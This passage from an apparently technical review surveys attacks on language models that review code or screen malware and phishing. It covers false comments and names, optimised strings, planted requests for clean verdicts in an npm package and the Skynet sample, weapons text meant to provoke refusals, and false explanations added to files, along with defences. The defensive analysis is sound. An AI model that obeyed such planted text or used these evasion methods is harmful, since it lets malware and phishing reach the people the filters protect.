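A test this strict can miss real effects. Thornton considers a 5-point rise in missed flaws large enough to matter in practice, but five lost detections and no gains would give p ≈ 0.063. The open models changed their verdicts so often that the test could have missed even a larger effect. If Llama had lost 22 detections and gained 11, a drop of 11 points, p would still have been 0.08. Each combination of model and sample also ran only once, so the results don't show how many verdicts would have changed if the model had reviewed the same version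 twice.

The totals are more informative than the separate tests. Together, the eight models lost 48 detections and gained 53 in 773 pairs of reviews. The pairs are not fully independent, because the models share the same samples, but such an even split makes it unlikely that these particular comments did much harm on average.

The apparent improvement in detection with the more elaborate comments (C5 to C7) was mostly because their 30 samples were easier. Those samples included no Java, and the models found 98.0% of their flaws when the code had no comments, compared with 90.5% for the other 70 samples. Thornton concludes that elaborate deception works no better than simple deception, but 30 easy samples are a weak test of that.

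A few samples did suggest that a comment had misled the model. Three models missed a flaw in a Java authorisation check when it came with adversarial comments. The commercial models lost 14 detections in all under the plain instructions, 10 under instructions that prescribed a fixed review procedure, and 4 under instructions to treat every comment as untrusted.

In these samples, flaws that were hard to find regardless of the comments were a bigger problem than false comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a login check that reveals secret data through the time it takes to run. Three missed a race condition, in which something changes after a program checks a permission but before it acts on it.

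### Thornton's four defences

Thornton then tried four ways to protect four of the commercial models.

| Defence | Overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | Missed flaws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C4) | 92.5% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | |
| Strip all comments | 93.2% | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Review with and without comments, and keep all findings | 96.1% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
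| Give the model a static analyser's findings to verify | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |

When Thornton stripped the comments, detection by DeepSeek Chat fell from 93% to 89%. Thornton argues that weaker models need the context in comments and advises against stripping them, but there is little evidence for this. The model also scored 89% on bare code in the main experiment, so this is the same four-point difference that was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also had higher detection rates without comments.

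The overall percentages make the defences look better than they were. The warnings about suspicious comments recovered none of the 57 missed flaws, yet overall detection was 2.6 points higher with them, which is impossible if both figures come from the same samples. Each model had about 290 runs per defence but at most 100 without a defence, so the defence runs must have included other versions, probably some of the easier ones.

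The static analyser recovered the most missed flaws, 27 of 57, but it had two advantages. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the benchmark, which is not true of flaws in general. The analyser's findings also include the suspected type of flaw, and the scoring program searches for those words, so a model that mentioned "SQL injection" only to dismiss the warning could be credited with a detection. Thornton checked 74 answers for problems with the keyword scoring and found one in which the model had only repeated a comment, but those answers came from the comment experiment, not from the test of this defence.

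The study included no safe code, so it could not measure false alarms. This matters most for the double review, because combining the findings of two reviews cannot reduce detections but may add false alarms.

A static analyser's notes can also be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 11 model configurations true and false notes about real C and C++ functions. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repaired version, and ran 16,572 audits in total. True notes barely improved accuracy. When a note falsely described a missing safety check as present, detection fell by 11 points for DeepSeek's chat model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models, compared with true notes about the same operations. When a note falsely described a check as missing from repaired code, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models looked for the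 check and found it.

Thornton's notes were all warnings, and a false warning is less dangerous than a false assurance. An attacker who wants to hide a flaw plants an assurance because it gives the model a reason to stop looking, while a warning directs the model to a particular place in the code.

Liu and Gao reduced the harm by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed the check. When notes gave false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant.

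### Predicting what a program does

Lam and colleagues found a much larger effect than Thornton did, in a different task. They gave 17 models short Python programs and asked what each program would output. When they altered the programs without changing the correct answers, performance fell by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

Thornton cites the 23.2% figure as the effect of misleading language, but it is a weighted average, and changes to the code's structure make up half of it. An earlier version of the paper reports the components separately.

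| Change to the program | Weight | Fall, immediate answer | Fall, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic names, convoluted conditions and useless code | 1/2 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Comments that contradict the code | 1/8 | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Printed messages that contradict the code | 1/8 | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Comments with a plausible but false hint | 1/4 | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Without the structural changes, the weighted average for immediate answers would be 21.8%, so Thornton's description is roughly right. But these are relative falls, while Thornton's study reports percentage points. Contradictory comments reduced accuracy by 13.5 points on average, which is still much larger than anything Thornton observed.

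Telling the models to ignore comments had almost no effect on immediate answers. When the more realistic programs contained contradictory comments, GPT-4o answered 45.7% of the questions correctly without this instruction and 45.9% with it. It answered 64.5% correctly when there were no such comments. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its score on clean code.

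Models trained to reason at length did better on most of the tests, but false hints could still mislead them. On the realistic programs, a hint reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, from 100% to 71.6%. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, also lost little accuracy, but it produced more than 32,000 tokens in 4 of 479 tasks. In one of these, its reasoning reached the correct answer, noted that the hint contradicted it, and repeatedly tried to reconcile the two until the output was mostly the word "Hmm". Because all of these models are now old, the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

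False comments can also raise a score. In a second task, models had to find an input that produces a given output, and contradictory comments improved their immediate answers by 4% on average. Many of these questions have several correct answers, and Lam and colleagues found that the comments had steered models towards shortcuts that happened to work. Comments may therefore influence a model even when its score stays steady.

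### Is fixed code harder to misread?

Thornton attributes the small effect to the model reviewing code rather than writing it. Comments can directly influence the code a model writes, but in a review the code already contains the flaw, and the comments have to override what the code shows. This would explain why false comments failed in Thornton's study, although an earlier attack called HACKODE had often succeeded.

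The HACKODE attack targets assistants that look up answers on programming websites. In *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) gave models correct reference solutions with a string in a comment that looks like gibberish to a person but that a program had selected for its effect on a model. Four small open models then wrote code with the attackers' chosen flaw in 84.29% of cases on average, and a real application did so in 75.92%. The strings were less reliable when the request and surrounding instructions were reworded. In five such tests, 83.58% of the strings worked at least once, but only 37.85% worked every time.

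The comparison with Thornton's study cannot isolate the effect of writing code instead of reviewing it, because HACKODE also uses optimised strings instead of false statements, and models with 7 to 15 billion parameters instead of leading commercial ones. Any of these three differences could account for the gap.

Other experiments keep the code fixed. Lam and colleagues asked models only to read a finished program, and ordinary false comments misled the models. Their task did not involve security. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) placed optimised strings in vulnerable C and C++ functions and asked models to classify the code. The table shows how often a string in a comment made a model call a function harmless after the model had correctly flagged the original.

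| Model | Flaws missed because of the comment |
|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| CodeAstra | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92% |

Optimised strings succeeded in 92% of cases and random strings of the same length in only 13%, so the presence of gibberish alone does not explain the result. GPT-5-mini's resistance is less impressive because the model also flagged 54% of harmless functions, and a detector that flags code so readily is hard to mislead into classifying code as harmless.

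Deleting comments blocked this route completely, but it also changed verdicts on code that nobody had tampered with. Llama 3.1 8B found 1,685 flaws in the code without comments and 1,552 with them. In that experiment, deleting comments helped a weak model find flaws, contrary to Thornton's explanation for DeepSeek Chat.

Optimised strings might work by a different mechanism from false statements. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested false statements written like ordinary developers' comments. An attacking model used these comments to try to hide 125 null-pointer dereferences, flaws in which a program tries to use a memory address that it never received, from four detectors. It revised the comments in response to each detector's explanations and got more than 90% of the flaws past each one, far more than a simple fixed comment did.

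This is the closest match to Thornton's task, and it contradicts the idea that fixed code protects a reviewer. It doesn't contradict Thornton's results, which Thornton limits to comments that stay the same. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors also ran on weaker models, the strongest being GPT-4o. They count an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds, with up to 60 attempts per flaw (ten styles of comment, each with an initial version and five revisions). If a detector's verdict varies from run to run, some of those successes may be luck.

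Pull request descriptions show a similar difference between fixed and revised text. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that carefully written descriptions let known vulnerabilities pass automated review. According to Liu and Gao, this attack hid 32 of 33 real flaws after the descriptions were repeatedly refined, while blunt, fixed descriptions could backfire by arousing suspicion.

The difficulty of the flaw probably matters too. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different information about its author, the purpose of the review or an earlier verdict. Every model was susceptible to this information. Susceptibility was 1.3 to 2 times as high for types of flaw that require reasoning about what the code means as for those with a recognisable surface pattern. Most of Thornton's samples were short, and the commercial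 models found about nine in ten of the flaws without help, so they were seldom unsure enough for a comment to sway them. Predicting a program's output offers no familiar pattern, which may be why comments had more influence on that task.

Shahriar and colleagues also found that reassuring context made most models less likely to flag any code as vulnerable. True detections and false alarms fell by similar amounts, and the models became no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. A study without safe samples, like Thornton's, could measure only the drop in true detections.

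Whether the code is fixed therefore seems to matter less than how clearly it reveals the flaw and how many attempts the attacker gets. None of these studies isolates the effect of the task, which would require giving one model the same code and misleading text and changing only the request. A small study of false names used almost exactly this design.

### Names that mean nothing to the computer

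After a filter has deleted every comment, the names in the code are still there. They belong to the active text e, because a parser needs them to connect each use of a variable or function with its definition, but as Clive Robinson pointed out, they serve only as labels. Write ρ(e) for the code after a programmer has changed a name everywhere it occurs. Then

I(ρ(e), h) = I(e, h),

but M(ρ(e), h) may differ from M(e, h). The equation fails for a few names, such as those that other programs rely on.

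A filter could replace names with neutral labels such as `var_1` instead of deleting them, but Lam and colleagues' renaming test suggests that this would make models less accurate. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points on the realistic programs, which had informative function names, and by 2.4 points on programs whose functions already had generic ones. When Sun and colleagues replaced names at random, models stopped flagging 7% to 30% of the security flaws they had found before.

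Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, examined deliberately false names in JavaScript. An obfuscator scrambles a program so that it still runs but is hard for people to read. It often moves names into an encoded list, called a string table, where the program looks them up as it runs. Deobfuscation is the attempt to make the scrambled code readable again.

Guzmán Lorenzo put false names into two programs before obfuscating them. One simulates forces to arrange the points of a diagram, and the other finds the shortest route between two places. In the simulation, the force that pushes points apart was named "attraction", and the factor that slows their movement was named "amplification". Claude Opus 4.6 then had to deobfuscate the code, and its version contained false names in all eight baseline runs for the simulation and all five for the route finder.

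In 15 of 17 answers about the simulation, the model used a false name in the code but correctly described the operation in a comment or in the accompanying text. Asking it to verify the names made no difference. The false names remained in all 12 runs that compared four versions of the request, even when the request warned that the string table might be adversarial.

Changing the task worked much better. The table shows how many of five runs kept each false name.

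| Request | Kept "attraction" | Kept "amplification" |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 3 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 0 |

Asking for a fresh implementation of the route finder removed the false names in all five runs. A check confirmed that the new programs kept the main steps of the originals.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from Thornton's explanation, since the model was least misled when it wrote new code. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model treats deobfuscation like translation, with the recovered names as the source text. Keeping those names may be right if the user wants to know what the original program contained, but a user who wants to understand what the program does needs different names.

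The model kept even implausible false names, such as "combustion" for the repelling force and "invoice" for an estimate of distance. But when Guzmán Lorenzo replaced all the simulation's terms with a consistent vocabulary from engineering, the model corrected them in all five runs. Perhaps it detected that the terms all came from another field, though the experiment doesn't establish why it corrected them.

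Guzmán Lorenzo also reports that false comments had no effect, but the experiment doesn't show that comments are safer than names. The false comments were in readable code, where the model also corrected false names. False names misled the model only after obfuscation, when the structure of the code was harder to follow. A fair comparison would add false comments to the obfuscated programs too.

The study also uses only two programs and relies almost entirely on one model, with three to six runs in most conditions. Guzmán Lorenzo designed and ran the tests and judged the 17 answers, knowing which names were false.

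Another reader may also receive the recovered code and see the false names in a clean, readable program. In a pilot test, Guzmán Lorenzo gave such code to new sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked them to check every name. Each model pointed out wrong names in two of three runs, but none of the six runs produced code with all the names corrected.

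## Attacks on filters that are themselves language models

A model that screens files for malware, or email for phishing, regularly reads text written by people who want it to make a mistake. An attacker who exploits a summariser or an agent has to make the model do something useful, such as repeat a false price or send away a key. A malware author only has to keep the model from flagging the file, because the malware does the damage itself once it is past the filter.

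### What changes when a model does the filtering

| | Rule-based filter | Model-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker controls** | The whole file, though excluded text rarely affects the verdict | The whole file, and any text in it may affect the verdict |
| **What the filter reads** | The active text | The active text and often the excluded text, in one context with the filter's own instructions |
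| **How the filter can fail** | No rule matches the harmful code, or the filter skips the file or crashes | The model overlooks the harmful code, obeys a request for a clean verdict, gives no answer, believes a false explanation, or gives too much weight to harmless text |

The safety condition, I(e, h) = I(e, h′), still holds for the computer that the malware attacks. It protects the defender when the filter also ignores h, because the attacker then gains nothing by changing h. To get past a signature, the attacker has to change e, and each change might break the malware.

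When the filter is a model, the same condition helps the attacker, who can keep a working e unchanged and try different values of h until M(e, h) is a clean verdict. How well this works depends partly on what the attacker can observe. An attacker who can submit files and see the verdicts can search for a good h. If the attacker doesn't know which model the defender uses, the text has to work on many of them.

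### Asking for a clean verdict

In December 2025, The Hacker News reported on a malicious package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Its name imitates a popular add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. When a developer installs the package, a script collects the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sends them to the attacker.

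Koi Security found that the package also contains a sentence meant for AI scanners, which tells them to forget everything they know and says that the code is legitimate and tested. The attacker stored the sentence in an unused variable instead of a comment, so a tool that deletes comments would leave it in place, as it would a misleading variable name.

Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever got the package past a security tool. Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of it. The package had 18,988 downloads by the time of the report, but this isn't evidence that a model had cleared it. A project of the Open Source Security Foundation had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. Vulnerability databases listed that version but not the later ones, which behaved the same way, and npm removed none of them. These failures are enough to explain why developers kept installing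 the package.

In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many virus scanners. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained an instruction for AI models to abandon their previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply with a fixed phrase reporting no malware. When Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the instruction and continued analysing the program.

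Skynet may have been an experiment. It prints the data it collects to the screen instead of sending it anywhere, and it sets up resources that it never uses. Check Point also thought the instruction was badly written, so its failure is weak evidence of what a more skilful author could achieve.

Phishing emails contain similar requests. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that the security company StrongestLayer analysed. A hidden part of the email contained irrelevant remarks in several languages and an instruction for a language model to classify the message as benign.

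A request like this in a malicious file shows that its author tried to influence a model. Showing that the attempt worked requires running the same filter on the file with and without the request and getting different verdicts. Nobody has published such a result for the npm package, and Skynet's instruction failed on both models that received it.

### Provoking a refusal

Shai-Hulud is a worm that has spread through software packages since September 2025. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintain. In May 2026, the group behind it released the source code, and imitations soon appeared. SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks* reports a total of 471 malicious package files in the June wave on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python.

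*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) explains that some of these files open with a passage resembling classified documents about weapon systems, which AI companies don't want their models to discuss. The passage is meant to cause a refusal rather than a clean verdict. When the model or a safety layer around it declines the task, the scanner never reports the malware further down in the file.

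Cohen, a researcher at JFrog, gave the same file to several AI systems in the ways people normally use them: in a chatbot, through an API, inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every mode tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the API | Blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware and the planted passage |
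| DeepSeek | Found the malware and the planted passage |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Found the malware and the planted passage |

The blocks came from guardrails, which are separate safety layers that monitor a model's input and output and can stop the answer. Cohen could sometimes see part of the answer before the guardrail stopped it. The model had already pointed out the scrambled code, the suspicious command that runs it and the planted passage, but the guardrail then replaced this analysis with a refusal.

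The position of the passage makes no difference to a guardrail that checks the whole file at once. Cohen suggests that the attacker put it at the top so that scanners that read a file piece by piece would stop before reaching any code.

Cohen does not give the number of runs or the model versions, and companies often adjust their guardrails. The table therefore records what some products did in June 2026, and they may behave differently now. But it shows that one model can give a full analysis in one product and none in another.

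### Why a missing answer becomes a pass

A company's script might send each new package to a model and block the package only if the reply contains the word "malicious". A refusal such as "I can't help with this" doesn't contain that word, so the script lets the package through.

The probability that a malicious file gets through is

P(passes) = P(clean verdict) + P(no answer) × P(passes, if no answer).

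For this script, the last factor is 1. If the attacker can make the guardrail block every reply, P(no answer) is also 1 and every such file gets through, however good the model is at recognising malware. If the script instead held back every file without an answer, the last factor would be 0, and the refusal would only create some extra work for the defenders.

The guardrail declines to discuss weapons in both cases. That is reasonable in a chatbot, where the person asking might want to build a weapon. The mistake is in the script, which treats a missing answer as a clean result. The intrusion detectors of 1998 also failed open, letting traffic through unchecked when they stopped working.

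Missing answers are also fairly common. Claude Opus 5.5 left about half of the replayed GitHub attacks unanswered, although those attackers sought secrets or labels. A filter that passes whatever it can't judge would let all of these attacks through.

None of the published accounts identifies a real scanner that let a package through because of a refusal. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) lists this as one of two ways model-based scanners can fail, but reports no tests. Cohen tested general-purpose AI products but not any company's finished scanner.

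A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the security company Socket's AI scanner had resisted the passage, since it had detected one of the packages in the campaign. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* shows that the detection doesn't settle this, because the passage wasn't in that package. The package contained only a loader, which searched the computer for the file with the malware and the passage.

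### Was the passage in a comment?

Cohen writes that the text at the top of the file was "Not a comment", but Socket, in an account that Schneier quotes, places it in a JavaScript block comment.

Socket's description is almost certainly right for the files it examined. JFrog's main report on the campaign also mentions a multi-line comment. Also, a JavaScript engine parses a whole file before running any of it, so several lines of ordinary English outside a comment would normally cause a syntax error and keep the malware from starting. The attacker could have put the text in an unused string instead, as in the npm package, but no one describes one in this campaign.

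Cohen may have meant only that the passage doesn't look like a programmer's comment, or may have examined a different file. The article describes an npm package that runs `index.js` during installation, while Socket and JFrog describe the comment in Python packages that contain `_index.js`. The argument about syntax applies to both files.

If the passage was in a comment, it was excluded text in the strict sense, and most rule-based filters would have skipped it. Socket notes that signatures, checks for unusually random data and rules about behaviour still work on these files. Cohen lists warning signs that can be detected without a model, such as an installation script in a package that should contain only type definitions. A filter that discards comments can therefore find this malware more reliably than a model whose guardrail reads everything.

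The companies also disagree about what the passage was for. According to StepSecurity, it instructed models to ignore the scrambled code and report the package as clean. Zscaler relies on this account and cites the file as an example of a false clean verdict. But OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, states that the file in a related package, gpsea, contained dangerous weapons material to trigger refusals. StepSecurity lists gpsea among the packages with the payload it analysed. JFrog's main report says the passage had a third purpose, to make coding assistants drop their safety rules when they load an infected project.

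These accounts may all be partly right. Socket found both fake system instructions and forbidden content in the comment, so one passage could have had several purposes. The attackers may also have used different passages in different packages. Only the refusal account is supported by a published test. StepSecurity and Zscaler explain how the passage could produce a clean verdict, but neither reports a model giving one.

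### Judgement and guardrail

Two months before Cohen's article, Guzmán Lorenzo reported that weapons-related text did not stop Claude Opus 4.6 from analysing code. As part of the study of false names in scrambled JavaScript, Guzmán Lorenzo also added inert text to a readable program, including false comments, legal threats and strings about weapons. The model recognised the text as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. Each test was a single run in Claude Code, one of the products that Cohen later found blocked.

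The two findings are compatible if the model and its guardrail are considered separately. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, the model judged the text correctly and no guardrail intervened. The partial answers in Cohen's tests suggest that the model also judged the text correctly there, but a guardrail deleted the result.

Nobody has tested why the guardrail reacted in one case and not in the other. The worm's author wrote a long passage to trigger it, and Guzmán Lorenzo's strings may have been milder. Anthropic may also have changed its guardrails between April and June, or Cohen may have used a newer model with stricter ones. Giving both texts to the same version of Claude on the same day would help show whether the text or the guardrail made the difference.

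When the program contained functions that worked like real malware, however, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all three of Guzmán Lorenzo's API runs, as did the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording of the request also mattered. With a program that contained false names but no malware, there were no refusals in five ordinary runs, but five out of five when the request presented the task as security work.

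This could be a problem for scanners, because their security requests often involve files that contain malware. However, Guzmán Lorenzo's program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "malware" and "do not run". A manual check of ten answers gave the same results, but these phrases could also appear in a useful warning. If some of the refusals were genuine, malware can cause them without any planted text, and a filter that lets files through when the model refuses to answer would miss some ordinary attacks.

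Deliberate attacks also worked on older models such as GPT-4o. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered programs without changing what the code does, and made the models refuse to analyse the code or misread it in up to 70% of cases.

### Supplying a false explanation

An attacker can also give the model a reason to consider the file harmless. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ALIBI* with 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's study of code comments is a separate work with the same name.

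Compiled programs are usually too long for a model to read directly, so the researchers' software extracted a summary of each file, containing its metadata, the system functions it uses and any readable text. The model used this summary to choose one of four verdicts: benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 original programs as malicious.

The researchers then added text to a part of each file that never runs and adjusted some metadata to match, leaving the programs' code unchanged. The text presented each file as part of a legitimate security product, which would have good reasons to use functions that look suspicious in other software.

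Gemini now classified 30 of the 35 files as benign. When the researchers replaced the story with direct orders to give a clean verdict, it classified none of them as benign. Each file had only one run per condition, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If Gemini's verdicts varied a great deal, it would probably have classified some of the files with direct orders as benign too.

In an earlier round, a general assurance of good intentions turned 14 of the 35 verdicts benign, compared with 29 for a story that explained the suspicious functions. The model still listed the suspicious evidence but interpreted it differently.

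Two newer models resisted better. The table shows their verdicts on the same 35 files with the added text.

| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

These counts follow from the percentages and averages in the paper. Choi and colleagues number the verdicts from 0 for benign to 3 for malicious and report how far below 3 each model's verdicts are on average. GPT-5.5 Pro's verdicts average 0.80 below 3, which is a total of 28 steps over 35 files. It rated 25 of the files as something other than malicious but none as benign, so it must have rated 22 as suspicious, one step below malicious, and 3 as unknown, two steps below.

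The researchers attribute all of these lower verdicts to the text, which probably overstates its effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude. They chose the 35 files because Gemini had rated the originals malicious, and the other two models may have rated some of them lower from the start. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files as suspicious both before and after the change. The researchers do not report how many of the nine belong to the 35, but any that do were not downgraded.

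A downgrade from malicious to suspicious can still help an attacker. Security staff usually deal with the most serious alerts first, so a file marked suspicious may wait while the malware runs. The text also lowered the models' stated confidence when they still called a file malicious. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence fell by an average of 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude. Both changes were statistically significant, but Claude's was too small to affect many decisions.

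Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 malicious Linux files and a version of the story adapted to Linux. Gemini classified 16 of them as benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude again classified none as benign, and GPT-5.5 Pro rated only one file below malicious, while Claude rated three. Many of the Linux files looked like programs for taking over routers and other small devices, and had little in common with a security product. The researchers think this mismatch made the story less convincing.

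They also tried a defence, telling Gemini that an attacker controls the text and metadata in a file and that any claims there need checking. The warning did not mention this particular kind of story. In a new comparison on the 35 Windows malware files, Gemini judged 29 benign without the warning and 15 (42.9%) with it. The warning changed 14 verdicts from benign to something more serious and none in the opposite direction. McNemar's exact test, which Thornton also used, gives p ≈ 0.0001 for this difference.

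The warning that claims might be false helped, but the summary gave Gemini little evidence for checking them. For example, it did not state whether the file had a valid digital signature from the company named as its source.

This may also explain why the text worked so much better than the fixed comments in Thornton's study, which hardly changed how many flaws the models found. Thornton's models could read the code and see the flaw, but Gemini had only a list of functions, and a program that records the screen could be spyware or a security tool. The explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different models and tasks.

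The added text also affected an ordinary virus scanner. Windows Defender had detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files, and it missed 10 of those 39 after the change. The extra section and altered metadata changed file features that Defender's detection rules use, even though Defender doesn't process the story's meaning.

### Diluting suspicious content

An attacker can also surround the suspicious part of a message with harmless text. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two such phishing emails. The first, a fake notice about renewing cloud storage, contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size text. The second imitated a health insurance announcement and included a scene from a romance novel in text almost the same colour as the background.

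Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection and report that it is the most common form they find in email. Attacks that openly command a model to ignore previous instructions, like those in the headlines, make up less than 1%. But the newsletter and the novel contain no instructions, so they are prompt injection only in a loose sense.

Spammers used the same idea against statistical filters long before language models. Such a filter learns from sorted mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. In a simple version, the score of a new message is

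S = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)],

where the sum covers every word w in the message. If S is above zero, the message is more likely to be spam. Suppose the words of a scam give a total of 6, and each word copied from a newsletter contributes −0.1. After 100 copied words, the score is −4. The filter then accepts the message, although all the suspicious words are still there.

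The formula treats each word separately, so the filter cannot detect that the newsletter is unrelated to the scam. A language model reads the words together and can detect the mismatch. Sublime's AI analyst did this with the second email and described the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade spam filters.

Choi and colleagues found something similar in small pilot tests with malware. When they added repeated harmless legal text to a file, the model recognised it as padding. Unlike the false explanation, the legal text did not explain the suspicious functions. The researchers tested too few samples to say how often padding fails, but their results suggest that harmless text can count against the attacker when it has no plausible reason to be there.

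Long padding might still work for a simpler reason. If the software cuts the end off long emails before the model reads them, an attacker could place the dangerous link in the part that is removed. The attackers in the two emails from Sublime's report, however, seem to have relied on the content of the hidden text.

Sublime detected both emails, so neither attack succeeded. A security company may never find out about the emails it misses, so it can easily publish only examples that it caught. Sublime's system also considers who sent the message and where its links lead, which hidden text doesn't change. Bertiger and Wescott think that enough hidden text could change a verdict if the other warning signs were weak, but they give no measurements. Wescott told IT Brew that the attackers are testing what they can get away with.

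Attackers often combine such text with older tricks against rule-based filters, according to Sublime Security. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes one such phishing email. Its link began at a real Google address, which makes it harder for a filter to judge where the link leads. The attacker also pasted in an unrelated customer support conversation to make the email look like normal business.

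The attacker put a passage for AI scanners between the link and the conversation, below a long blank space. It imitated technical data from a web browser, and part of it was in the first person, as if it were the model's own notes. It ended with a promise to ignore any embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted the model to adopt the passage as its own policy and overlook the phishing link. The passage was in small grey letters, which a recipient who scrolled far enough could have read. Sublime's AI analyst classified the email as malicious, and the passage was one of the main warning signs.

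## Defences and what they cost

Some defences make the model's output independent of excluded text, while others let the model read that text and only make a bad result less likely. The difference matters most when an attacker can try many wordings, because a model that resists 95% of them still fails on the rest.

Let D be the software that prepares a document for the model. The model's output is independent of the excluded text if

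D(e, h) = D(e, h′) for every h and h′.

The model then receives the same tokens whatever an attacker writes in h. Instructing the model to ignore comments cannot meet this condition, because the model still processes them. The condition also does not protect against a false statement in e.

One document can contain both dangers. Suppose a project has repaired the `greet` function from the first section by adding a length check. A stranger opens an issue on GitHub claiming that `load`, the function that supplies the names, has limited them to 15 characters since version 2.4. This is false, as `load` accepts names of any length, but the stranger asks the project to remove the check in `greet` as redundant. In an HTML comment in the issue, the stranger also orders the project's triage agent to label the issue "ready", which is the signal for a coding agent to start work. If the triage agent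 obeys the order and the coding agent acts on the claim, the security flaw will return.

### Stripping

Stripping deletes excluded text before the model receives the document. GitHub strips hidden characters from users' input to its Copilot cloud agent and does not pass on HTML comments in issues or pull request comments. In the replay of real attacks from GitHub, no model followed an attack once the comments were removed.

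The software has to delete each kind of text at a step where it can still recognise it.

| Excluded text | Where software can recognise it | What deletion can cost |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | When it parses the page or Markdown | Projects' instructions and markers for their own agents |
| Elements hidden by styling | After a browser has applied the styles | Menus and panels that open with a click |
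| `alt` and `aria-label` attributes | When it parses the page | Descriptions of pictures and names of buttons |
| Invisible Unicode characters | After it decodes the text, before the tokeniser | Some flags, and correct spelling in Persian and Arabic |
| Comments in code | When a parser separates them from the code | The programmer's reasons and explanations |

A web page can contain any character as a numeric code, so a program that removes invisible characters before decoding the page will miss those written as codes. If the program converts the page to plain text before removing words hidden by styling, it can no longer identify which words were hidden.

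The text that the software treats as hidden must also match what the display hides. GitHub shows everything inside a code block, even text that looks like an HTML comment, so a rule that simply deletes anything resembling a comment could remove part of a bug report about HTML. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* explains that GitHub ignores styles that would hide text in a README, but package registries and code editors may apply them, so which text is hidden depends on where people read the file.

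HTML comments are the obvious place for defences to start, because 105 of the 107 popular repositories with hidden text for AI in their README had it there. Of the other two, one had it in an element hidden by styling and one in invisible Unicode.

But stripping every comment can also disrupt the projects it is meant to protect. In the issues, pull requests and comments that Nakibly and Babo searched, it would have removed 43 attacks and 2,238 other passages meant for AI, about 52 for every attack. Of those other passages, 986 were coordination markers that a model reads directly. Without the marker, an agent might start a task that another agent has already claimed.

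Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author. The software deletes hidden text written by outsiders and keeps hidden text written by the project's own members and bots. Outsiders' hidden text then can't affect the output, provided that no outsider has taken over a member's account.

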